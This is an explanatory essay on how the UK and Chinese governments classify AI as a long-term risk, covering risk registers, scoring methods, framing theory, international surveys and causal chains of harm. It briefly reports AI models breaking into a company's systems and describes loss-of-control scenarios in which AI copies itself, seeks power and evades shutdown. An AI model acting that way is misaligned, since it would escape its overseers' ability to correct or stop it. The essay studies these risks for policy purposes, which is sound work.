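# Why governments treat AI as a long-term global risk, and how that framing shapes policy

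## Long-term risk and policy framing: the basic ideas

Some governments now include artificial intelligence (AI) in their official lists of dangers to plan for, alongside floods, pandemics and climate change. The same governments hope that AI will make their economies richer. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a 2025 assessment of 26 slow-moving threats to the country, includes both views in its four-page entry on AI. Officials wrote that the technology will probably bring "huge gains in productivity", but that the most advanced systems may help someone design bioweapons. They also listed biased decisions, fraud, lost jobs and a shrinking income-tax base among the risks.

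The entry is consistent, because one technology can do all of these things. But a minister who reads it still has to decide whether to treat AI mainly as an opportunity to pursue quickly or as a danger to contain, because money and officials' time are limited and some laws that serve one aim hinder the other.

### Frontier AI

The British entry deals mostly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model is a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text, images and other data, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A single general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about virology. Today's leading model stops counting as frontier AI within a year or two, as more capable ones replace it.

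Governments treat frontier models separately partly because these models have no single use, whereas regulators usually control a product by its use, as they do with medicines or aircraft parts. New abilities also tend to appear in the leading models first, so officials who test those models get some warning before cheaper systems catch up. The UK government expects easier access, especially to open-source models that anyone can download and run, to strengthen less sophisticated attackers.

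Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, argued in October 2026 that failures and malicious use could become far more serious as frontier systems grow able to act on their own, the Emirati news agency WAM reported in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He also worried about ownership, because companies abroad develop much of the technology Britain will depend on. He called this a question of national security and of "democratic power", ITPro reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

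The focus on frontier models leaves out harm done by simpler systems, such as a crude algorithm that wrongly flags benefit claimants as fraudsters. British officials acknowledge in the 2025 entry that many of the risks also apply to a broader range of AI systems.

### Acute, chronic and global risks

The UK government divides risks into acute and chronic in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). An acute risk is a discrete event that requires an emergency response, such as a major fire, a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a continuous challenge that erodes the economy, security or way of life over many years. The guide's examples of chronic risks are climate change, antimicrobial resistance (microbes that no longer respond to drugs) and the evolving impact of AI.

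The National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, includes acute risks but not chronic ones. When the Cabinet Office published the 2023 edition, it explained in *About the National Risk Register* that leaving out chronic risks would make the register more usable for emergency planners, and that chronic risks needed their own process.

AI only partly fits the chronic category. Job losses and mistrust of the news can build up over a decade, but a hacker can shut down a water company in an afternoon. Officials therefore treat AI as a condition that makes acute events more likely or worse, much as a warming climate does with storms. *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the Cabinet Office's announcement of the 2026 register, lists seven new acute risks. Several are cyberattacks, on targets including water infrastructure and police systems,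 and the department linked them to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. The officials responsible for each acute risk must now show how chronic risks contribute to it.

Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them, is harder to classify. If it happened suddenly, it would be an acute event caused by AI, and the analogy with climate and storms would no longer help. The UK government's October 2026 plans included preparation for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems, which is planning for an acute event.

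A risk is global when the harm crosses borders and no state can prevent it alone. The World Economic Forum, the foundation behind the annual Davos meeting, defines global risk by size instead. *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) includes any event or condition that would hurt a significant share of the world's output, population or natural resources, a definition The Indian Express reprinted in *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). The two definitions cover many of the same dangers, but size alone does not explain why governments negotiate. Pat McFadden, the minister who introduced the British analysis, gave a better reason when he wrote that no country can mitigate climate change, or manage its reliance on global supply chains, alone.

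The argument for joint action on frontier AI is that its risks cross borders. A company can train a model in one country, customers can use it in a hundred others, and an attacker in any of them can use it against a hospital somewhere else. British law can bind a British hospital and perhaps the attacker, but it has much less power over a foreign developer. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham therefore called on nations to agree common safeguards so that humans keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries for its 2026 Global Risk Report, and they still rated cooperation between governments as the most effective response to global risks of all kinds.

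Plenty of AI harms are not global in this sense. If a council buys a biased screening tool, the council can stop using it.

### Likelihood times severity

Analysts usually express the size of a risk as a product:

risk = likelihood × severity

A 10 per cent chance of losing £1 billion and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing £100 billion both give an expected loss of £100 million. Multiplying probability by loss lets a government compare frequent, smaller harms with rare disasters, provided that someone can estimate both numbers.

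The Cabinet Office places each acute risk on a grid of likelihood and impact rather than multiplying the two. Likelihood has five bands, from below 0.2 per cent to above 25 per cent. Officials judge impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and international order. They score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines likelihood as the chance that this scenario occurs at least once in the assessment period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two for malicious acts because those threats change faster. A future pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill scores 5 for impact, with a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent.

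The same grid is harder to fill in for AI. Flood planners have long records, and the assessment behind the 2023 register used some 25,000 pieces of data, but frontier AI is only a few years old. Its incidents include a case in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Incidents of that size help analysts estimate how often similar ones happen, but they are little help in estimating the risk of a catastrophe. The absence of catastrophes so far is little help either. If a disaster had an even chance of striking each year, four quiet years in a row would still occur one time in sixteen. A short clean record therefore cannot rule out even a very large danger, though it does not show that the danger exists either.

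The technology also changes while officials are assessing it. The UK government wrote in 2025 that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, a figure from a 2023 review. At that pace, it would double six to eight times over the register's two-year window, reaching 64 to 256 times its starting level. The figure is old, and more computing power does not mean proportionally more danger, but an estimate made for one generation of models may be a poor guide to the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, said in November 2026 that it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, as IBTimes UK reported in *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

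Severity is no easier to estimate, because the worst outcomes have never occurred. There are no casualty figures from an AI-designed pathogen or from a system that permanently escaped human control. Analysts have to reason through a chain of steps and guess how likely each one is, so small disagreements about the steps can become very large disagreements about the result, even between sensible people who have read the same papers. If a catastrophe needs five things to go wrong in turn, an analyst who gives each step a 50 per cent chance arrives at about 3 per cent overall, while one who gives each step a 10 per cent chance arrives at one in 100,000.

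The "reasonable worst case" is also hard to apply to AI, because it excludes highly unlikely extremes and people disagree about whether the extreme outcomes of AI are highly unlikely.

British officials responded by replacing probabilities with scenarios for chronic risks, writing that the systemic and enduring nature of these risks makes probabilistic assessment less effective. Other bodies ask experts for their opinions. In the World Economic Forum's survey of more than 1,300 experts, adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th among risks over two years and fifth over ten. This is good evidence that experts regard AI as a long-term worry, but a ranking of opinions cannot be converted into a likelihood.

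### How framing works

Even with perfect numbers, the way options are presented would affect people's choices. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed this in 1984 with an imaginary disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Each would save 200 people on average, but 72 per cent of subjects chose the certain option. The experimenters also described the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. With this wording, only 22 per cent chose the certain option.

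Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, used the experiment to explain an idea that several disciplines had employed loosely. Entman, an American scholar of political communication, defined framing as selection and salience: a speaker picks out some aspects of reality and makes them more noticeable, so as to promote a particular reading. Frames, in his account, have four functions:

- they define a problem;
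- they identify its cause;
- they pass a moral judgement;
- they suggest a remedy.

His example was American news coverage during the cold war. Journalists picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side.

Entman considered what a frame leaves out as important as what it includes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, he wrote, American leaders and reporters argued over whether to attack Iraq at once or give sanctions more time. Their debate left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so few people supported it and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. He also cautioned that a text may perform only some of the four functions, and that a frame researchers find in a text has not necessarily influenced its readers. Both cautions apply to government documents.

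Three framings of AI compete in government. The table applies Entman's functions to each in its pure form.

| Framing | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | AI may do serious harm | Abilities outrun safeguards; some people want to misuse them | Exposing the public to uncontrolled systems is reckless | Testing, incident reporting, legal duties, international agreement |
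| Growth | Productivity is weak and public services are under strain | Firms and agencies adopt AI too slowly; computing power and skills are scarce | Delay deprives people of jobs, income and better treatment | Investment, data centres, training, lighter rules |
| Race | A rival state may pull ahead | Rivals invest heavily; the home country hesitates | Falling behind leaves the country exposed | Support for domestic developers, military adoption, limits on rivals' access to chips |

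The same fact can support the risk, growth and race framings. Rapid growth in computing power is a warning to someone focused on risk and a promise to someone focused on growth, while a defence ministry may see it as a measure of who is ahead. Policies can overlap too. A government can pay for a data centre under the growth framing and continue under the race framing, changing only its stated reason. The race and risk framings are harder to reconcile. According to the 2025 British entry, an AI arms race could make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse.

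The table leaves out at least one rival view. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a text from campaigners who fear human extinction, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen in favour of faster technological progress, and a statement by researchers who stress present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. The extinction text fits under risk, and Andreessen's manifesto fits mainly under growth. The researchers share the concern with harm but distrust forecasts of catastrophe, and some would refuse certain systems outright, which none of the table's three rows includes. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each story narrows the range of policies that look reasonable. Their evidence is one text per group, none of them by a government, so it shows how this narrowing could happen but not how often it does.

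### Which framing leads

In practice, governments mix the three framings, sometimes within a sentence. In July 2026 Darren Jones, then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, described AI as both a new tool for cybercriminals and a huge opportunity for Britain's economy and security. Governments nearly always hold both the risk framing and the growth framing, but they differ in which one they put first.

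The order in which a government presents AI's benefits and risks gives a first hint of how it frames the technology. On 9 November 2026 Burnham joined a call on AI with the French president. *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), the UK government's summary, put the promise of cancer and dementia treatment first and the risks after it. Three weeks later his office led with the warning that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves, and gave the benefits a clause or two. This is limited evidence because press officers choose the order, and the first occasion was a friendly call while the second was an appearance before a committee of senior MPs.

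The differences between the framings are clearer when they conflict. A company might, for example, build a model that would raise productivity and that a rival state will match within six months, while testers cannot rule out that it would help someone make a bioweapon. A government that puts risk first holds up the release. One that puts growth first looks for conditions under which the company can sell the model soon, and one that puts the race first worries most about losing its six-month lead.

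Narayan emphasized risk in his October speech, when he told developers not to release a system whose dangers they cannot adequately control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, pointed out that the accompanying announcement included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. On her reading, the speech put risk first, but companies remained as free to release their models as before.

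## How AI gets onto official lists of long-term risks

British officials had been including AI in their risk documents for about three years before Narayan's speech. How these lists classify a risk affects what officials then have to do about it. They write a scored emergency scenario for an acute risk but only a description for a chronic one.

### From the 2023 register to the 2025 analysis

The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) lists 89 risks, from assassinations to volcanic eruptions. AI is not among them, but a short passage on chronic risks calls it "another risk being examined" and says its effects span chronic and acute risks. Its examples are that AI could increase harmful misinformation and, if the country handled it badly, reduce economic competitiveness. The concern about competitiveness is closer to the growth framing than to the risk framing.

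The 2020 register included some chronic risks, but officials reorganising the lists removed them from the classified assessment in 2022 and then from the public register. The separate process for chronic risks did not exist yet, so in 2023 AI was classed as a chronic risk but had not been assessed.

The UK government published the *Chronic Risks Analysis* on 8 July 2025 and described it as its first assessment designed for medium- and long-term risks. The Cabinet Office developed it with the Government Office for Science, the team that supports the chief scientific adviser. They consulted departments and outside experts and settled on 26 risks in seven themes. AI comes under technology and cyber security, along with the dominance of global technology companies. Officials published assessments of 25 risks and were still reviewing the other, the effects of end-to-end encryption.

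For each risk, officials began with the published literature and asked academics and other departments to challenge their conclusions. They then looked ahead, using existing government scenarios and running workshops where there were none. For AI, this produced lists of short-term trends and longer-term uncertainties, such as how many jobs will disappear. Finally, they mapped which risks were most likely to affect one another. They linked AI to five other chronic risks, including fraud and disinformation, and to two acute ones: a cyberattack and a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack.

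The UK government did not rank the 26 risks or give them probabilities. The analysis groups them by theme, so readers can't tell from it whether officials worry more about AI than about other listed risks, such as plant pests.

Instead of ranking the risks, officials suggest that an organisation pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios in which they combine. Their example uses cyber threats, AI and skills shortages. Criminals use AI to design ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Firms try to hire more people to defend their systems, but too few people have the skills, so many firms stay exposed. The organisation then traces the consequences from one year to more than twenty years ahead. This is a good way to find trouble that arises when two moderate problems combine, but it is less useful to a minister dividing a budget, who needs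 to know which problems are worse.

Officials also warn workshop groups against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", since the future will most likely be a mix of good and bad. This warning is sensible for most of the 26 risks, but with AI it may steer people away from the extreme outcomes that worry some researchers most. In the same advice, officials recommend brainstorming sessions in which nobody rejects an idea as too improbable, so a group could still discuss those outcomes.

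### What an acute entry would add

In the main register, a department or other government body is responsible for each acute risk and scores it. The published entry also shows how uncertain the scores are, based on the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind it, and outlines what responders would need.

The AI entry has no worst-case scenario, no scores and no list of what responders would need. Officials listed three existing bodies under mitigations: AISI, an AI laboratory in the National Health Service, and a research programme on AI and cyber security. A hospital manager could learn from the entry that AI may bring more cyberattacks, but not how severe an attack to prepare for.

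The government's partial answer is to plan for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, so that the same capabilities work whatever the cause. If hackers use AI to cut off electricity, the plan for a blackout still applies. Covid-19 tested this reasoning. Planners had built their pandemic scenario around influenza and assumed that much of the plan would fit other respiratory diseases. Afterwards they rewrote the scenario to cover a broader range of diseases. An AI system that people could not switch off might likewise need a response that no blackout plan contains.

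Moving AI into the acute register would solve only part of the problem, because the register's scales suit national emergencies. An event scores the maximum of 5 for fatalities once it kills more than 1,000 people, so 2,000 deaths and two million deaths score the same. Officials also focus on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. These choices make sense for British emergency planners, but they make the register less useful for assessing a global catastrophe.

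In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a minister in the department, replied five days later in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026) but did not say whether it would. He wrote that the government keeps every risk in the register under review, and that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which covers the full range of AI risks, including loss-of-control scenarios.

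So at least one department has put loss of control on a list. But Jarvis gave no likelihood, severity or response plan for it, and a register devoted to AI does not list it alongside pandemics or wars. The 2026 national register did add some of AI's effects to its list of acute risks, through new cyberattack entries that the Cabinet Office linked to AI.

### Checking an official number

The British AI entry contains few numbers. One is a doubling of training power every three to four months, which amounts to eightfold to sixteenfold growth in a year.

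Officials cited the UK Government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), written by an expert panel led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and Google vice president. The panel reported that the computing needs of the largest models had grown by a factor of 10 billion in ten years. That is tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months, which is consistent with the official figure.

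More detailed work suggests slower growth. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training compute has recently grown by a factor of four to five a year, doubling every five to six months. It finds a similar trend separately in notable models, frontier models, the top language models and the top models within leading companies. These groups overlap, but their agreement still makes it less likely that the result comes from an odd choice of models.

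The official figure may partly describe an earlier period. *AI and Compute*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, when developers had just begun to build much larger models. But Epoch AI also estimated growth of only about fourfold a year for 2010 to 2022, so the choice of which models to count probably matters too.

The gap widens quickly because growth compounds. The government plans to publish its next analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could last until July 2029, four years after the first one:

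| Rate of growth | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure (doubling every 3 to 4 months) | 8 to 16 times | 64 to 256 times | about 4,100 to 65,500 times |
| Epoch AI (4 to 5 times a year) | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times | 256 to 625 times |

Even Epoch AI's slower rate supports the officials' general point that AI is changing fast, because at either rate a 2025 assessment could be badly out of date by 2029. But the officials relied on a source more than two years old when they wrote that computing power "is currently doubling" at the faster rate, and the figure stayed in after a process that included outside experts.

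### What the surveys measure

The British government did not rank its chronic risks, so people who want to compare AI with other dangers often turn to two international surveys. The World Economic Forum publishes its survey every year. The UN published its first in 2025, using data from 2024, and its second on 15 September 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | When they answered | Risks | Position of AI |
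|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2026 report | Over 1,300 | August to September 2025 | 33 | 30th over two years, 5th over ten |
| United Nations, first report | Over 1,100 in 136 countries | 2024 | 28 | 17th for importance |
| United Nations, second report | About 1,300 in 155 countries | February to April 2026 | 28 | 12th for importance |

All three drew on people from government, business, academia and civil society. The World Economic Forum calls its respondents "experts", while the United Nations (UN) calls its respondents "stakeholders". Respondents rated risks that the organisers had already chosen. For its first survey, the UN reviewed more than 40 risk reports, identified over 100 risks and cut them to 28.

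The World Economic Forum found that adverse outcomes of AI climbed further between its two-year and ten-year risk lists than any other risk. The gap was similar in the previous year's report, where AI ranked 31st over two years and sixth over ten.

Some increase over a longer period is simple arithmetic. Suppose that an event has a constant 0.5 per cent chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is:

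1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

This gives 1 per cent over two years and 4.9 per cent over ten. The chance is higher only because the period is longer. A longer period raises the chance of every risk whose yearly likelihood stays constant, but it does not change their order, because an event that is more likely than another in each year is also more likely over ten years. If respondents had ranked constant risks by likelihood alone, AI could not have climbed 25 places. They probably expect its dangers to grow compared with those of other risks.

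That inference is uncertain, because the Forum ranks risks by severity rather than by likelihood alone. Respondents may combine the two, in which case a rare disaster can overtake a common nuisance over a longer period even if neither risk has changed. For example, if only the first strike counts, a nuisance with an even chance of striking each year and a cost of £1 billion has an expected cost of £0.75 billion over two years and about £1 billion over ten. A disaster with a 0.5 per cent yearly chance and a cost of £50 billion has an expected cost of £0.5 billion over two years and £2.4 billion over ten. This effect could explain some of AI's climb. However, the Forum's commentary suggests that the risk itself will grow, since it discusses how AI could affect jobs, societies and global security over the next decade.

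AI's low rank on the two-year list, 30th, also depends on how the organisers divided up the risks. Misinformation ranked second and cyber insecurity sixth, and AI can make both worse. Someone who fears widespread AI-written propaganda next year may give misinformation a high score and AI a low one, so AI's rank probably understates how much respondents worry about it in the near term. The UN survey combines AI with other frontier technologies and treats the concentration of power through technology as a separate risk, so AI's positions in the two surveys are not directly comparable.

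AI rose five places in the UN survey between 2024 and 2026, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's report *대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위* (2026). The underlying change in its score may be small. The UN calculates importance from respondents' views of likelihood and severity, and in 2024 the scores ran from 23.4 for an event in space to 37.2 for failure to act on climate change. AI scored 31.0 and the risk in 12th place scored 32.1, so an increase of just over one point would have lifted AI five places that year.

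Concern about AI also seems to have spread across regions. In 2024 AI was among the ten most important risks in two of the UN's seven regions: Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and North Africa and Western Asia. By 2026 AI-related risks had also entered the top ten in Europe and North America, according to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026). The UN wrote that concerns about AI and frontier technologies "rose sharply".

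Respondents to the first UN survey also estimated when each risk would seriously harm a large part of humanity. For AI, 42 per cent chose 2025 to 2031, the highest share for any risk in that period. AI came first among the dangers that people expected soon but had not yet seen on that scale. This does not make it the most likely disaster of those years, because respondents placed each risk in only one period. The 84 per cent who thought misinformation was already doing such harm could not also choose a later date for it.

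Respondents also judged how well international institutions could cope with each risk. AI ranked 21st of the 28 risks for preparedness in 2024 and had fallen to 24th by 2026, when Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reported the ranking. The low rating helps explain why a risk in the middle of the table for importance still gets attention from diplomats. In its first report, the UN put AI among 11 "global vulnerabilities", risks that respondents considered both important and poorly prepared for.

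The second UN report warns that its rankings "measure perceptions of risk", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). Pandemics, for example, fell eight places in two years, to 20th, which the United Nations attributed to attention shifting six years after Covid-19. A drop in attention does not make a new virus less likely. Similarly, AI may have risen partly because people heard more about it, and its rank alone does not show how much of the rise reflects a real increase in danger.

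### How far "top risk" is accurate

AI ranks fifth of 33 risks on the World Economic Forum's ten-year list, so "top risk" is a fair description there, but it fits the Forum's two-year list badly. In the 2026 UN survey, AI ranked in the upper half, while failure to act on climate change came first and large-scale war fourth. The British government calls AI a serious long-term risk but has not said that it is worse than the other 25 risks on its list.

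The surveys also do not show what governments think. Officials were among the respondents, but the headline rankings mix their answers with those of executives, academics and campaigners, and an official's answers do not commit a government to anything. States have acted together on AI, for example in a 2024 UN General Assembly vote in favour of global AI governance, which the British analysis mentions. But a state can vote for common rules because it fears catastrophe, wants a share of the benefits, or distrusts the countries that lead the field.

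Claiming that governments in general see AI as a top risk would require comparing their national assessments, not just citing the British documents. A country can leave AI off its list because its officials consider the danger small, or because the list covers only sudden emergencies, as the British register did in 2023.

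## The reasons governments give, and what they leave out

British officials explained why AI worries them, though they did not rank it against other dangers. Their reasons are short claims spread over four pages, and most state only part of a longer causal chain. Writing out the missing steps shows where each chain could fail.

### Six causal chains

The argument about misuse starts with skill. Many people would like to break into a bank's computers, but few know how. An AI model can write code for the attack or explain a technique, so the attacker needs less training. More people can then try, and skilled criminals can try more often, so more attacks succeed. The UK government applies this reasoning to hacking, fraud, organised crime, images of child sexual abuse and, in a diagram of connected risks, bioweapons.

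Fraud takes far fewer steps than an attack with a bioweapon. A fraudster with a convincing email has little left to do, while someone with instructions for making a pathogen still has to obtain materials, get the biology to work in a laboratory and release the result. AI adds to the danger only if it helps with a step that was stopping the attacker.

Loss of control can happen without anyone meaning harm. Developers build systems that do longer tasks with less supervision, and these systems improve faster than the methods for testing and correcting them. A company uses one anyway. The system does something its operators did not intend, and they notice too late or cannot stop it. British officials described only the first part of this sequence, listing "outpacing safety measures" among the challenges of rapid progress without explaining what would follow. Their entry does not use the phrase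 "loss of control", although the science department's own register includes such scenarios.

In the economic chain, firms automate office work, some employees lose their jobs, and the government collects less income tax and may have to spend more on benefits and retraining. Officials added that job losses and unequal global access to AI could both increase inequality. They also wrote that AI might assist workers more than it replaces them, in which case the later steps would not follow.

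Lost jobs would not necessarily mean lost revenue. Elsewhere in the entry, officials wrote that safe use of AI could increase tax revenues. Revenue could rise or fall, because automation moves money from wages to profits, and both are taxed. Suppose a firm pays £1 million a year in wages, taxed at 30 per cent, and replaces the staff with software that costs £400,000 a year from a foreign supplier. The Treasury loses £300,000 in tax on wages but gains £150,000 from a 25 per cent tax on the extra £600,000 in profit, leaving it £150,000 worse off. If half the staff found new jobs at their old pay, the tax on their wages would make up the difference.

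Frontier AI concentrates power because it is expensive. Only a few large companies have the data and computing power to train the leading models, and they spend the earnings from those models on the next ones, which makes it harder for others to catch up. In a separate entry on global technology companies, officials noted that two companies controlled 70 to 90 per cent of the British cloud computing market in 2023. The officials worried that dominant firms might eventually threaten to relocate unless governments offered low taxes and less regulation. A government that gave in would also find it harder to act on misuse or job losses.

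AI also makes false content cheaper to produce and more convincing. More of it circulates, some people believe it, and others stop trusting what they read. Officials wrote that mistrust of government, the media and technology companies could grow, especially among people affected by job losses. Trust could fall even if few people believed the fakes, because a politician could dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated.

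An arms race causes harm less directly. Each state wants the economic and military advantages of AI and fears that a rival will get them first, so it speeds up development and avoids commitments that might slow it down. This makes the agreement on misuse that British officials hoped for less likely, and criminals and terrorists face fewer obstacles.

### Present harms and forecasts

British officials separated current evidence from short-term trajectories and longer-term uncertainties. The table shows where they put each chain.

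| Chain | Current evidence | Short-term trajectories | Longer-term uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Hacking, fraud, abuse images | Easier access helps less skilled attackers | None given |
| Loss of control | None given | None given | None given |
| Economic erosion | Automation could disrupt industries and reduce income tax | Job losses appear only as a source of mistrust | How many jobs disappear and how many new ones appear |
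| Concentration of power | A few companies dominate the market | None given | Firms press governments for low taxes (in the separate entry on technology companies) |
| Disinformation | Convincing false content | Growing mistrust | None given |
| Arms race | None given | None given | Rivalry blocks agreement on misuse |

Officials included possible effects of AI under "current evidence" along with observed ones. They stated as fact that a few companies had come to dominate the market and that AI systems can produce biased results, but wrote only that automation "could" disrupt industries and lower income tax revenue.

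The entry gives the least detail about the deadliest possibilities. Officials gave bioweapons eight words in a diagram, with no date or steps, and did not describe AI escaping human control at all. They may have had good reasons, since a public document is a poor place to explain how to build a weapon. But the entry does little to explain why AI might be catastrophic rather than merely harmful.

The entry also leaves out surveillance. Officials mentioned privacy because developers train models on personal data, but they did not discuss police forces or employers using AI to watch people.

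### China's stated reasons

China's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses many of the same concerns. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, guided the work, and experts from universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei took part, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The framework covers nearly thirty risks and is not binding. Version 3.0 was out by 23 September 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, so version 2.0 shows official reasoning as of September 2025.

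The Chinese drafters went further than British officials by proposing a way to grade risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European standards experts, lists five levels, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on what people use a system for, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is.

Both countries describe nearly the same path to misuse, but the Chinese drafters gave more of the steps. They explained that developers train models on very broad data, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some systems can also look up further material. They warned that terrorists could use this to acquire know-how and even make weapons. Jiang (2025) quotes this warning in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article for the state-run newspaper China Daily. Both governments also worry that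 open-source models will help criminals.

The Chinese drafters were much more explicit than British officials about loss of control. They wrote that nobody can rule out a sudden leap in which AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control". They suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Self-awareness is not necessary for this scenario, since a program could copy itself and evade shutdown without being conscious.

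Like the British officials, the Chinese drafters expected automation to reduce demand for labour. The British had considered the effect on the income-tax base, whereas the Chinese drafters considered the effect on the social order, warning that AI was upending conventional views on employment, childbirth and education.

Senior Chinese officials have also expressed concern about an arms race. At Davos in early 2025, one of the country's top seven officials warned of unrestrained AI competition, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, an expert report from the China-based World Internet Conference, says cooperation is also difficult because countries differ in how developed they are, how well they can govern AI and what they want to govern first. If that is right, ending the rivalry between the leading powers would not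 be enough to produce common rules.

The clearest difference between Britain and China is over political content. British officials worry that false content will destroy trust. Chinese rules also cover content that the state considers politically harmful, whether or not it is false, so a truthful article criticising the Communist Party could count as a risk. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes rules from 2023 under which AI services able to influence public opinion must undergo security assessments and follow "core socialist values". Sheehan and Singer say the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far has been control over politically sensitive content. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a similar judgement by the Asia Society, an American organisation, that controlling information is the government's top concern.

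The British and Chinese governments both worry about depending on foreign technology, but for different reasons. British officials focused on the market power of a few global companies. China has a particular concern about supplies because the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to it. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists "supply chain security" among the risks in version 1.0 of the Chinese framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists it among the governance measures in version 2.0.

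Official concern in China continued in 2026. Concordia AI reported in September that the country's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the risks of combining AI with biology. The same month, Kevin Xu, founder of an American technology hedge fund, told the news agency AFP that there were "more similarities than differences" between Chinese and American concerns about AI safety (*AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, 2026). Xu is one investor, but the overlap between the British and Chinese lists suggests that the similarity extends beyond China and the United States.

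A government can easily list a danger, so the list alone does not show how seriously Chinese officials take it. Sheehan and Singer give two reasons to think the framework is more than diplomacy. Officials released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event instead of waiting for the United Nations meetings a week later, and TC260 had drafted a plan for technical standards within four months of version 1.0. But Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives more weight to development than to risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because its experts considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

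### When the same capability helps and harms

British officials listed the rewards of AI under "additional benefits from taking action". They expected safe use of AI to raise efficiency and growth, and perhaps to improve work-life balance. AI could also help doctors diagnose illness, researchers discover drugs and emergency services predict hazards. The heading implies that safety measures help a country get these benefits, though many people would see such measures as a burden.

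CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety by a Chinese state-affiliated institute, makes a similar case. It describes AI adoption as a flywheel, in which innovation leads to new uses and those uses lead to more innovation. It argues that industry can grow sustainably only if it builds safety into the flywheel.

The two aims conflict when the same capability serves both good and bad purposes. A model that predicts how molecules behave can help a chemist find a medicine or a poisoner find a toxin. A model that finds flaws in software can help a security team repair them or an intruder exploit them. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University report on misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, describes AI as an important force for economic and social development that may also amplify risk.

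Developers cannot always remove a model's harmful uses and keep its helpful ones. The Chinese framework recommends excluding sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training. This would make the model less useful to terrorists, but a vaccine researcher or a weapons inspector may need some of the same facts.

Controlling access sometimes works better. If hospitals and software companies can use a flaw-finding model for three months before anyone else, they have time to fix what it finds. If everyone gets it on the same day, an intruder can break in through any one flaw that a hospital has not yet fixed. Early access works less well for biology, because developing a vaccine usually takes much longer than correcting a few lines of code.

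The argument does not apply to every harm on the British list. Bias in a recruitment tool is a defect, and honest users lose little when a developer corrects it. Job losses are harder to separate from the benefits, because the employer saves the wage that a worker loses. A safety test cannot prevent that loss, but a government can tax the employer's gain and support the people who lose their jobs.

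### Do long-term dangers crowd out present harms?

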